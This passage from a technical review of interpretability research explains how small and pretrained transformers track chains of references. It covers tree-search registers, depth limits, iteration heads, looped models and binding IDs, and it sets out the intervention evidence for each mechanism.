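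Probe results support the first step. At the position of the child, a probe identified the complete edge with an F1 score of 1.00 after the first layer, up from 0.11 before it. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The score for identifying the goal from the final position rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The weights of the first two heads also showed the expected matching, but the MLPs made it impractical to analyze the weights of later layers this way.

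For the climb itself, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. They predicted that the head in layer $\ell$ supplies the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. They therefore paired trees that had the same node at that height but could differ elsewhere, and replaced the head's output in one with its output in the other. From the losses, they calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

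$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement did not worsen the model's predictions, and a score of 0 means that the predictions were no better than giving every token equal probability. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges.

This result ties each layer to a particular step of the climb, which the experiments on assignment programs don't do. However, a head that contributed nothing would also pass causal scrubbing. The model's design partly addresses this problem, because only attention can bring edges to the final position and each layer has just one head, so these heads together must move them there. Repeating the test with trees that have different nodes at the chosen height would show how much each head matters.

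On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did. In the last two layers, the same replacements made the model assign high probability to wrong answers, so those heads must do something else when five steps aren't enough.

### Partial paths in spare positions

For longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions whose content it doesn't need, such as commas or tokens whose information it has already copied elsewhere. They call these positions register tokens and describe them as working memory. These tokens resemble the memory tokens in the translation and Sudoku models, but nobody added them for this purpose.

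After several layers, the final position might hold the path B→C→G while a register holds A→E→B. Because the two paths share B, the final position can add the register's path to its own and move from B to A without traversing the edges in between.

The registers come before the goal in the input, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Each register position has a default starting node instead. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from a different node if node 6 hasn't appeared yet or is a leaf. The model therefore computes partial paths that it may not need.

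To find out what the registers contain, the researchers first inferred the expected partial paths from the attention maps, which they could do because the heads attended almost entirely to one position at a time. They then trained a probe to predict these paths from the register vectors after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. The score supports their interpretation of the maps, but it doesn't show that the model uses the paths.

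An intervention provided the causal evidence. The researchers replaced the register vectors after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct node. They tested 10 sets of 1,000 examples, all at forks where the model had to choose between branches:

| Distance to the goal | Effect of replacing the registers |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 edges | None |
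| 5 edges | Minimal |
| More than 5 edges | Significant |

How the effect varies with path length matters more than its size. The registers began to matter at about the path length where the model no longer has enough layers to climb the whole path from the goal, as the account predicts. If the replacement simply disrupted the model, short paths should have suffered as well.

The experiment doesn't show that the model reads a particular path from a register. An experimenter could test this by inserting a partial path that leads to the other branch and checking whether the model switches to that branch. The current evidence shows that the registers' contents matter on long paths, but the account of how the model merges them is still an interpretation of the attention maps.

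The predictions on long paths depended on the registers and also on a fallback that favours children of the current node that aren't leaves, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. After layer 6, probes at the final position identified the children with an F1 score of 98.20 and the leaves with one of 95.76. The weights of the last two heads suggest that they compute this preference by lowering the score of each edge's child and raising the score of its parent. Most nodes inside the tree are therefore lowered once and raised once, while leaves are only lowered. The heads skip the edges that start at the current node, so its children aren't lowered, and those with children of their own score higher than other nodes.

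Like the line-1 shortcut, this fallback works alongside a more systematic mechanism, but for a different reason. The shortcut is left over from early training and is still used where looking up names could give the answer. The fallback helps where climbing can't reach far enough.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations suggested that other orders involve similar mechanisms with different registers. The role of a particular comma is therefore specific to one input format, though the use of spare positions may be more general.

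### Which parts rest on interventions

The two accounts combine several kinds of evidence, and some of their parts have no causal test:

| Part of the account | Interventions | Probes, attention maps or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: the number moves along the chain | Replacing vectors and head outputs | None needed |
| Names and numbers occupy separate subspaces | Swapping components | Classifiers that selected the components |
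| The model keeps no complete table of variables | None | Probes |
| Brinkmann and colleagues: the first layer joins parents to children | None | Probes and weights |
| Each later layer climbs one edge | Causal scrubbing | Attention maps, and weights for layer 2 |
| Registers hold partial paths | Replacing register vectors | Attention maps and a probe |
| The model favours children that aren't leaves | None | Probes and weights |

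Soni and colleagues replaced keys and queries separately in the reference-back task, but neither of these studies did. Their experiments therefore show more about what information moves through the model than about how a head finds the next link. The name swaps in the assignment model come closest to showing how a head does this, and the weights of the tree model's second head support the same conclusion.

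The direction of the search also differs. In the assignment model, values move forward through the lines before the query arrives, and the query retrieves the result. In the tree model, only the computation in the registers happens before the goal is known. The main search starts after that and brings one node after another to the final position.

### How depth limits the length of a chain

If each layer follows one link, a longer chain needs a deeper model. In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) reached a similar estimate from theory. They proved that a simplified transformer without MLPs can't reliably perform a single lookup in the prompt with one attention layer, but can with two. For three chained lookups, they suggested six layers, two per lookup.

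A transformer can do much better than this because it processes all positions at once. Suppose every line starts with a pointer to the line before it in the chain. In the next layer, each line can copy its predecessor's pointer, so that it now points two links back. Another such layer extends this to four links, and another to eight, because each lookup uses pointers already extended in parallel at other lines.

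Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, used this idea to prove that a transformer can follow $k$ references with

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. The brackets mean rounding down, so three references need three layers and 16 need six. Their task chains the induction head's lookup, with each search starting from the token that the previous one returned. A common conjecture about parallel computing implies that small transformers can't manage with substantially fewer layers.

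Trained models showed the same scaling. Sanford and colleagues trained models on sequences of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16. By comparison, backward chaining in a six-layer model reaches only five edges from the goal. The trained models' attention maps closely matched the intermediate steps of the construction, although the researchers didn't intervene on them.

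Stronger evidence of parallel merging comes from graph search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers without a causal mask learned to find the next step towards a goal in a graph. The researchers changed individual attention weights, measured the effect on the output and on later attention, and then altered parts of the input to find what each important weight depended on. They found that each node's position gathers the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer can merge two such sets. They detected this algorithm in trained models but not in an untrained one.

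The sets can double in size at each layer, but the trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. One model, trained on searches of up to 12 steps, could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. The researchers point out that the models had more layers than the task required, so training did not require them to merge as efficiently as possible. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also proves, for a hand-built construction, that each additional layer doubles how far ahead a model can check before each move.

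Models don't always learn doubling, and some advance at a rate between one link per layer and doubling. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes the doubling mechanism as hypothetical and contrary to its experimental results. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) report an intermediate rate in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. They trained a small addition to one layer of the pretrained model Qwen3-8B, keeping the original weights fixed, so that it could follow long chains of assignments. They then used a probe to measure how far along a chain the lines contained information about which chain they belonged to. In seven successive layers, this information reached lines 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 16.

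Some of those layers advanced by one line or not at all, and one advanced by four. Attention reached gradually further back, covering several earlier lines at once instead of making jumps of doubling length. When Jin and colleagues blocked the link to the previous line of the chain in the layers where the information was spreading, accuracy on chains of six to 12 lines fell to chance. Blocking it in later layers had almost no effect.

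Depth is a stricter limit when the facts are in the model's weights instead of the prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions that combine two to four of them. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of facts in the chain. Probes and interchange interventions indicated that the models looked up one person after another in successive layers. A likely reason is that the prompt contains no positions for the intermediate facts, so the model can't merge them in advance and has to find Robert before it can look up Robert's instructor.

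The assignment programs do have such positions, and some of Wu and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the model following one link per layer. The model was trained on chains of up to four hops but remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13, as long as the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, and the number moves between lines mainly in layers 6 to 9.

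One possible explanation is that earlier layers combine the references, which lets the number skip several links later. The tracing experiment couldn't detect this because the two programs it compared had different numbers but the same names. Skipping would also explain why the signal vanishes partway through four-hop chains.

The programs with long chains may also have been easier than they look. If they had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would have left only three lines for distractors, one of which was the number on line 1. A model could do well by picking a number from a later line, without following the chain. Longer programs with more distractors would test this. To test whether the model combines references, researchers could change a link in the middle, such as q=b to q=d, and trace that change through the layers, as Jin and colleagues did in pretrained models.

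## State carried from step to step

A transformer can follow only a limited number of steps in a chain in one pass through its layers. To follow a longer chain, it has to run the layers again and carry an intermediate result from one run to the next. A model that generates text can carry the result as a token, while a looped transformer passes on its internal vectors and produces no text until the end.

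### How an iteration head works

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied written steps on tasks that update a single state $s$ once for each input $x_t$:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the parity task, the model receives a string of bits and has to determine whether the number of ones is odd (1) or even (0). The state starts at 0, and every 1 in the input flips it. A training sequence contains the bits, an end marker, and then all the successive states. Leaving out an initial token that names the task, the sequence for the five bits 1 0 1 1 0 is:

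| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that the model has just written the 0 at position 9, which is the parity of the first three bits. It now needs the fourth bit. Two layers with one head each are enough:

1. The first head attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 6. The residual stream already contains the current position, 9.
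2. The first MLP computes 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.
3. The second head uses this result as its query and attends to position 4, which holds a 1.
4. The second MLP combines this 1 with the previous state, 0, and the model writes 1.

An iteration head is this whole two-layer arrangement, despite its name. The model doesn't need to look up the previous state, because that state is the latest token and therefore the input at the current position. So an attention map shows the model fetching the input bits but doesn't show it reading its own state. No head attends to the older states at positions 7 and 8, although they remain visible, so the written text works like a single register.

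### When iteration heads emerge

Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and 128 dimensions on strings of up to 32 bits. The attention maps showed the expected vertical line at the end marker in the first layer and the expected diagonal across the input in the second. The maps hardly changed with the values of the bits.

The researchers then removed every attention route except the first head's attention to the end marker and the second head's attention to the right bit, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either of these two routes, accuracy fell to near chance. Both routes are therefore necessary in this model, and together they are sufficient, which an ordinary ablation of one head could not have shown.

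In another experiment, Cabannes and colleagues separated fetching bits from updating the state. They took a model trained to copy its input and retrained only its second MLP on parity. Copying requires fetching the same bits as parity, but the model can ignore the previous state. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs, so the attention layers must already have supplied what parity requires. In other settings, the update was spread over several components.

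A model can write correct steps without an iteration head. On parity, a one-layer model learned to write the correct states, so it must have used a different mechanism. Models with few dimensions struggled with the subtraction, because many pairs of positions have to produce the same query. The query for the fourth bit, for example, comes from positions 9 and 6 with five input bits but from 10 and 7 with six. Some models avoided part of this work by storing each bit together with the one before it, so the second head only had to attend to every other position.

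Iteration heads formed more easily than on parity when the task was to multiply the state by the input, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 11. After 200 epochs on this task, models needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity, compared with about 1,000 from scratch. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is slow to learn because it has many solutions, which pull training in different directions. The multiplication task rules out many of these solutions because its result, unlike parity, depends on the order of the inputs.

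These models learned a separate vector for each position. Strings much longer than those in training would use positions whose vectors were never trained, so the mechanism cannot be relied on at those positions.

### Changing a written step

With an iteration head, changing the 0 at position 9 to a 1 should make the model write 0 at positions 10 and 11, which would reverse the final answer. The model would not correct the error, because neither head attends to the first three bits again.

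In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) made edits of this kind with models that solved multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming problems, which are solved by combining solutions to smaller problems. When they randomly changed values in the chain of thought, the later steps and the final answer changed accordingly. The models also did about as well when the chain contained only the tokens that store intermediate results, or when it stored these results in a latent form. This supports the comparison with program variables, because the models depended on the stored values rather than the surrounding words. Zhu and colleagues also warn that models can take unintended shortcuts between steps.

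Editing the text works much like an interchange intervention but doesn't require access to the model's internals. It is also less precise, because the new token changes the internal vectors at its own position and can change those at every later position. The edit therefore doesn't show which of these vectors a later step used.

### Filler tokens

Extra tokens can help even if they carry no information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with a row of identical dots, so the text itself couldn't store a result. Transformers trained this way solved two algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately.

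The dots help because every layer computes a vector at each dot. In a search for three numbers with a given sum, for instance, the model could check different combinations at different dots and collect the results at the final position. This adds parallel work but not successive steps, because the dots are fixed in advance and no intermediate result returns to the first layer as input.

The finding refutes the argument that a model must be storing results in its text if writing more tokens makes it more accurate, but it doesn't contradict the editing experiments, in which a particular value determined the values that followed. The model may also store intermediate results in the vectors at the dots. Extra positions can provide storage, computation or both, as with the memory tokens in Sapunov's Sudoku model.

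Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use dots only with specific, dense supervision. Their result shows that this is possible but doesn't imply that ordinary chains of thought work this way.

### Following a cycle one pass at a time

Cabannes and colleagues regard the need to turn every state into a token as a limitation of transformers. Looped transformers don't have to do this.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained such models to walk around a cycle. The input lists the 16 edges of the cycle in random order, followed by a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The main looped model applies a block of four layers eight times. The researchers compared it with an ordinary model of 32 different layers, which does the same amount of computation with eight times as many parameters. Neither model received any training signal for the intermediate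 nodes.

| Learning rate | Looped runs that solved the task | 32-layer runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Looping made the task easier to learn, but the ordinary model could also solve it with a suitable learning rate. On a cycle of 32 nodes, where walking backwards never shortens the route, neither model learned all 15 hops. One of three looped runs learned the first six hops, and no 32-layer run learned more than the first.

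To see what the looped model stores, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes on the position just before the answer. The nodes along the route became decodable one after another. For a route of eight hops, a model with 16 passes advanced about one hop per pass in two of three runs, while a model with four passes advanced several hops per pass. In the 32-layer model that solved the task, no nodes of a four-hop route were decodable in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30. One looped run with 16 passes also reached the answer without nodes 2 to 7 ever becoming decodable, so looping doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps can be decoded.

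The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In one run, the answer after each pass was the node reached after that many hops. The lens gave nodes that the walk had already passed a probability of at most 0.10, although probes could still detect them for about two more passes. These old nodes may simply be fading, though the probe results alone could suggest that the model keeps a short history of its route.

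A causal test replaced the vectors at the answer position with those from an input that had the same cycle but a different starting node. The model then gave the answer for that other input every time, provided the replacement came after the second pass in two runs or the sixth in a third. The state at this position therefore determines the answer. But because both inputs have the same cycle, the test can't show whether the state stores the current node or other information about the copied route.

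A stricter test took the state from a different cycle with the same starting node. If the state holds only the current node and the number of hops left, the model should continue from that node along the edges of its own cycle. It did so in only one of five runs with eight passes and in none with 16, probably because the state also contains information about the cycle it came from. There is therefore good evidence that the state carries the walk forward, but only weak evidence that it stores the current node separately from information about the cycle.

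The experiments trace the states but don't identify the heads that fetch each next node. Sesodia and colleagues also leave open whether a model that takes several hops per pass could walk further if run for more passes than in training. In the model with 16 passes, the walk ended by the twelfth pass, and no node became decodable after that.

### A register and a moving address

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, identified both the stored state and the attention that fetches the next instruction. Each input names an entity and a series of relations, like "Ann, mother, employer, city", and the model must give the entity at the end of the chain. The facts are in the model's weights, so each step needs only the current entity and the next relation. The models had three layers with two heads each and no positional encoding. They were trained on chains of up to 11 relations,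 with a training signal only for the final answer.

The researchers treat attention maps as descriptive evidence and pair them with decoding and interventions. They studied two designs. The first, MR-Loop, adds the input to the state again on every pass and runs one pass per input token. On each pass, a head in its third layer attends from the answer position to the next relation. The logit lens recovered the current entity at the answer position every time, even on chains of 14 relations. The answer position therefore seems to act as a register that holds the current entity while the model reads the relations as a list of instructions.

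Liang and colleagues tested the register by replacing the vector at the answer position with one from another chain at the same pass. If the register holds the current entity, the model should apply the original chain's next relation to the other chain's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range. Attention stayed on the same relation, so the swap changed the stored contents but not the lookup. This closely matches the "y=9" test in the register example.

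Finding the next relation is harder to explain, because the model has no positional encoding to count with. The experiments show that each relation's vector carries a marker for whether the model has already used it. To isolate the marker, the researchers compared each relation's vector at the pass that fetches it with its vector two passes later, and averaged the differences. They then intervened at the fourteenth relation:

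| Vector at the fourteenth relation | Correct next entity |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.8% |
| Its own vector from two passes later | 9.4% |
| The later vector plus the average difference | 93.8% |
| The later vector plus a random direction of the same length | 9.4% |

With the later vector, the model skipped the relation as if it had already used it. Adding the marker made the relation available again.

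The address is thus a property of the stored item, and it changes from pass to pass. In the reference-back model of Soni and colleagues, by contrast, the query selected the item by register name. In this model, replacing the state or the queries at the answer position with those from another pass moved the selection to that pass's relation in only 0.9% of cases. The marker advances through attention between neighbouring relations. When the researchers removed this attention after the eleventh relation, accuracy on the later intermediate entities fell from 84.0% to 0.6%.

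The second design, DR-Loop, receives the input only once and was trained with a random number of passes between two and eight. It stores each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it, and the active region moves forward by one or two positions per pass. With 15 passes, it answered 85.9% of 14-relation chains correctly. Swapping the vector at the fifth relation for one from a chain with a different starting entity gave the predicted new answer in 73.4% of cases.

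This model also shows that a probe or lens can overstate how much usable information a memory holds. Five passes after an entity first appears, the logit lens still identifies it 96.9% of the time. But when the researchers copied one of these old vectors to the active region, the model gave the correct next entity a probability of only 0.038, versus 0.650 for a fresh vector. Adding a fixed direction to the old vector raised the probability to 0.698, so the old vector still contained the entity, but in a form the next step couldn't use.

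### Where the longer chains fail

The mechanism in MR-Loop works beyond its training range, but not indefinitely. Final accuracy was 70.3% on chains of 19 relations and 1.6% on chains of 29. If every step had the same chance of failing and the model never recovered, 70.3% after 19 steps would imply an error rate of about 1.8% per step and an accuracy of about 58% after 29. The actual accuracy is far lower, so the steps must become less reliable.

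Liang and colleagues found two causes. The marker for unused relations keeps a strength of about 28 up to the fifteenth relation but drops to 9.1 by the twenty-third. The register also deteriorates in longer inputs, even at steps the model handles well in shorter ones. Replacing the register's vector with the one from a shorter version of the same chain raised accuracy on the next step from 5.5% to 83.6%. The register may deteriorate because of the leakage that affects hand-built lookups on long inputs, but the experiments didn't test this.

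On other tasks, models generalised to longer inputs without representing every intermediate state. Suppose each step of a task multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, the states 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model can get the right result without distinguishing them. On tasks that allow such merging, success on longer inputs is therefore weaker evidence of step-by-step memory.

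### Training sets the pace

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a moving region like DR-Loop's in a different task. Each token stands for a way of reordering four or five objects, and the model has to give the combined effect of all the reorderings up to that point. The correct outputs appear from left to right, at a steady pace set by the number of passes in training. For reorderings of four objects, the small models gave these median speeds:

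| Training passes for $n$ positions | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The models learned to go only about as fast as training required. This agrees with the results for walks around a cycle, where models with fewer passes took more hops per pass. It also shows that looped models don't necessarily learn the doubling method that Sanford and colleagues described, even when it would need far fewer passes.

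Running more passes than in training can help because the solved region spreads slowly, but too many can lower accuracy. One group of models was trained with about eight passes for inputs of 32 tokens. At test time, they got 69% of the outputs right with eight passes and 97% with 16, because the solved region had time to reach the last positions. With 48 passes, accuracy fell to 78%.

Four models were trained on a standard parity benchmark using 32-bit strings, with one pass per bit. Two of them solved 96% to 100% of 128-bit strings, but none of the four solved any 256-bit strings.

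Zhang and colleagues also replaced the vectors at single positions partway through the computation. The damage spread only to later positions that the model had not yet solved. A solved position therefore no longer depends on earlier positions in the way an unsolved position does. They traced the routing to the first attention layer of the repeated block.

The models differed in what happened at the altered position. Models for reorderings of four objects almost always kept the wrong value permanently, as a memory would, but one model for reorderings of five objects restored the right value within a pass. When the researchers inserted solved states from another input, the four-object models kept at least 97% of them, while the five-object model returned to its own values 99% of the time. The five-object model evidently recomputes its results from the input, so its stable outputs don't behave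 like stored values. The advancing region looks the same in both kinds of model, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

### Two states in a puzzle solver

*One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) studies a looped model that carries two complete states between passes, each with a vector for every cell of a Sudoku or maze. The same four-layer transformer updates both states. It takes the puzzle as input when it updates the first state, $z_L$, but not when it updates the second, $z_H$. Each cycle updates $z_L$ four times and $z_H$ twice, and the model runs for at most 16 cycles.

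Decoded with the model's output layer, $z_H$ always gives a complete proposed solution, even when that solution is wrong. $z_L$ leaves some cells undecided, and these cells change from one update to the next. Only $z_H$ receives a direct training signal, so decoding $z_L$ with the same layer may not reveal its function.

Having two states didn't help by itself. When both updates included the puzzle, the model solved 52.1% of Sudokus, about the same as a model with only one state (51.1%). When only L-updates included the puzzle, it solved 60.0%. Adding a special token to mark the type of update also raised accuracy, to 58.2%, which suggests the model needs to distinguish the two updates before it can use the states differently. In mazes, the corresponding advantage was small and not statistically significant.

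Attention maps averaged over the eight heads in each layer show that attention is more local in L-updates than in H-updates. In the last layer, cells with no rule violations nearby gave the 20 other cells in their row, column and box a share of attention about 0.24 higher in L-updates. Shen and colleagues report this as an increase of about 47%, which implies shares of roughly 0.76 in L-updates and 0.52 in H-updates. Attention spread evenly over all cells would give these neighbours about 0.25, so H-updates also favour them, although the paper describes H-updates as global.

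To test whether trained models use these patterns, the researchers restricted attention in every head and layer. They left the last H-update of each cycle unrestricted because it produces the answer. In mazes, the neighbourhood is the surrounding five-by-five window.

| Change to attention | Sudokus solved (%) | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 71.0 |
| L-updates: spread evenly | 0.0 | 0.1 |
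| L-updates: neighbourhood only | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| L-updates: equally many random cells | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-updates: neighbourhood excluded | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| H-updates: spread evenly | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| H-updates: neighbourhood only | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| H-updates: neighbourhood excluded | 0.8 | 68.5 |

L-updates need access to the neighbourhood in both tasks, but that alone is not enough. The results for H-updates fit the "global" label only in mazes, where restricting attention to the neighbourhood reduced the number of solved puzzles. In Sudoku, the same restriction made little difference, while blocking attention to the neighbourhood severely hurt performance. The map correctly shows that H-updates attend more widely than L-updates, but in Sudoku their attention outside the neighbourhood matters less than their attention within it.

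The "neighbourhood only" restriction in this comparison didn't completely block distant information. Every cell could still attend to a few extra tokens at the start of the sequence, and those tokens could attend to every cell, so they could relay information across the grid as memory tokens do.

Freezing either state while the other continued to change reduced accuracy to zero on both tasks, so the model depends on both states. But no experiment tested a prediction of which digit would change when one cell's vector was replaced, and none ran the model beyond 16 cycles.

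### Whether attention settles into fixed stages

In Liang and colleagues' models, attention moves to new positions on each pass. Larger looped models trained on ordinary text can behave differently. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models on mathematical word problems and compared the models' internal vectors and attention maps across passes.

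In three of the models, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with added loops, the vectors at each layer soon settled at that layer's own fixed point, so the model went through the same series of vectors on every pass. The attention maps settled too, because a layer's weights are the same on every pass and nearly identical inputs produce nearly identical attention. Within a pass, the layers still differed in how widely they spread their attention, and they often followed the same order of stages as an ordinary language model does from its first layer to its last.

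Ouro, the fourth model, never reached a fixed point. Its attention maps were similar across the first eight passes, but its stages drifted when it ran for many more passes than in training. To test the role of stability, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 passes and varied how much of the previous state each pass retained. A model that retained a quarter of its state kept the same stages and predicted text equally well far beyond 16 passes, while one that retained all of it drifted and predicted text less well.

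These results answer the question about stages for the stable models, but they don't show that each pass performs a step of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a state stops changing, any two later passes must look alike, and skipping one can't affect the answer. This is true whether the earlier passes ran a step-by-step algorithm or took a shortcut. Among 64 small looped models that all solved their training tasks, measures of similarity between passes could not distinguish the models that generalised to longer inputs from those that didn't. Evidence for a memory must come from the early passes, while the state is still changing.

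The evidence for large models is thin. Sesodia and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues (2025) that found little sign that Huginn performs one reasoning step per pass. They suggest the study's method may be partly responsible, because it used a form of logit lens and no trained probes. In their own models, probes revealed the steps in most runs, while the lens tracked every step in only one run for each number of passes.

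### Written and hidden states compared

An experimenter can change the state of a written parity calculation by replacing a 0 with a 1, and the correct continuation is easy to work out. In a looped model, the experimenter first has to find the position, pass and layer that hold the state, then replace the vector there with one from another run. That vector also carries other information. When Liang and colleagues inserted a vector with the correct entity but a different history, the probability of the correct next entity still fell from 0.745 to 0.344. A failed swap in a looped model may therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the new vector doesn't match the rest of the run.

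Writing a token also removes small errors. A model that assigns 90% probability to a 0 writes the same 0 as one that assigns 99%, so the difference doesn't reach the next step. Looped models carry such differences forward, which may be one reason their markers and registers deteriorate on long chains. But a wrong token stays wrong unless the model checks it against the input, which an iteration head never does.

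Written steps are easier to test only if they hold the state. If changing a written value leaves the later steps and the answer unchanged, the model may have a second copy of the value in its internal vectors, or it may be using the text as filler. Distinguishing these cases requires the same interventions as in a looped model.

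## Evidence from pretrained language models

Most of the models described so far learned one task, or a few related ones, from data that researchers built for the purpose. Pretrained language models learn from general text, which is not designed to teach them to store and retrieve values, yet they can answer "y?" after reading "x = 7, y = 2". Researchers have studied these models with the same kinds of intervention, mostly using short texts about people, drinks and boxes instead of registers.

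### Tags that tie a name to its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's model LLaMA-30b short texts, for example one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to keep Bob tied to Thailand and Alice to France. In their account, it marks each pair with a tag called a binding ID. The tag consists of two vectors, one added to the name's representation and one to the attribute's:

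$$\text{name: } f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the name, $a$ is the attribute and $k$ is the number of the pair. When asked about Bob, the model uses his tag $k$ as an address to find the attribute with the same $k$.

The first test changed only the contents, replacing the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in another text. The model then answered as if Alice lived in the new country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. This is the "y=9" test from the register example. The second test altered the positional encodings so that the two countries traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply finding a country by its place in the text.

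The third test moved the tags and left the names and countries alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the names. The table gives the accuracy of the answers relative to the original text:

| Tags exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
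|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracies near zero mean that the model gave the other person's city, because a damaged model that guessed between the two cities would be right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairing, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

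The tags also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags on texts with three people, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. Tags estimated on the same task gave 0.88, tags from a task about fruits 0.80, tags from a task about coloured shapes 0.71, and random vectors 0.31. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, though one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. The experiments changed what the model stores and did not trace the attention heads that compare the tags.

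### A reference copied to two places

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a lookup from the story to the answer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see the other, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup holds is "unknown".

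The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then uses these marks in a procedure that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback:

1. The position of "beer" receives a copy of the marks for Bob and the bottle. This copy is the address.
2. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the final position receives another copy, the pointer.
3. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches what the model stored beside it.

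The first of two successive lookbacks retrieves only the mark for "first drink", and the second uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer". Unlike a lookback, an induction head needs no copied pointer, because the repeated token supplies the query.

The most telling test replaced the vector at the final position with one from a run on a second story. The answer to the original question was "coffee", the second drink in its story. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. In Llama-3-70B, vectors from layers 34 to 52 of the second run changed the original answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. A vector that held a pointer to the first drink would have this effect, but one that held the word "tea" could not. Vectors from layers beyond 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so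 by then the model had retrieved the word.

Another experiment added sentences about who could see whom. The researchers replaced vectors with those from a version in which the character did see the other's actions. Replacing them at the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing them at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, the two replacements worked only together. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. What this lookback fetches is less certain, and can't be determined from stories with two characters.

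These patches show the positions and layers where information is located, but not which heads move it. The 80 cases also came only from questions the model answered correctly. Many smaller models could not do the task reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% without the visibility sentences and 31% with them.

### Position, name and direct pointer

Order is enough to tell two items apart, but longer lists require more information. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models then combine three ways of finding an item: its group's position in the list, the name in the question (the lexical mechanism), and a direct pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

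The direct pointer works around a limit of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't hold information about "tea" because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a name whose position holds "tea". It must first get a pointer to "Tim" from elsewhere.

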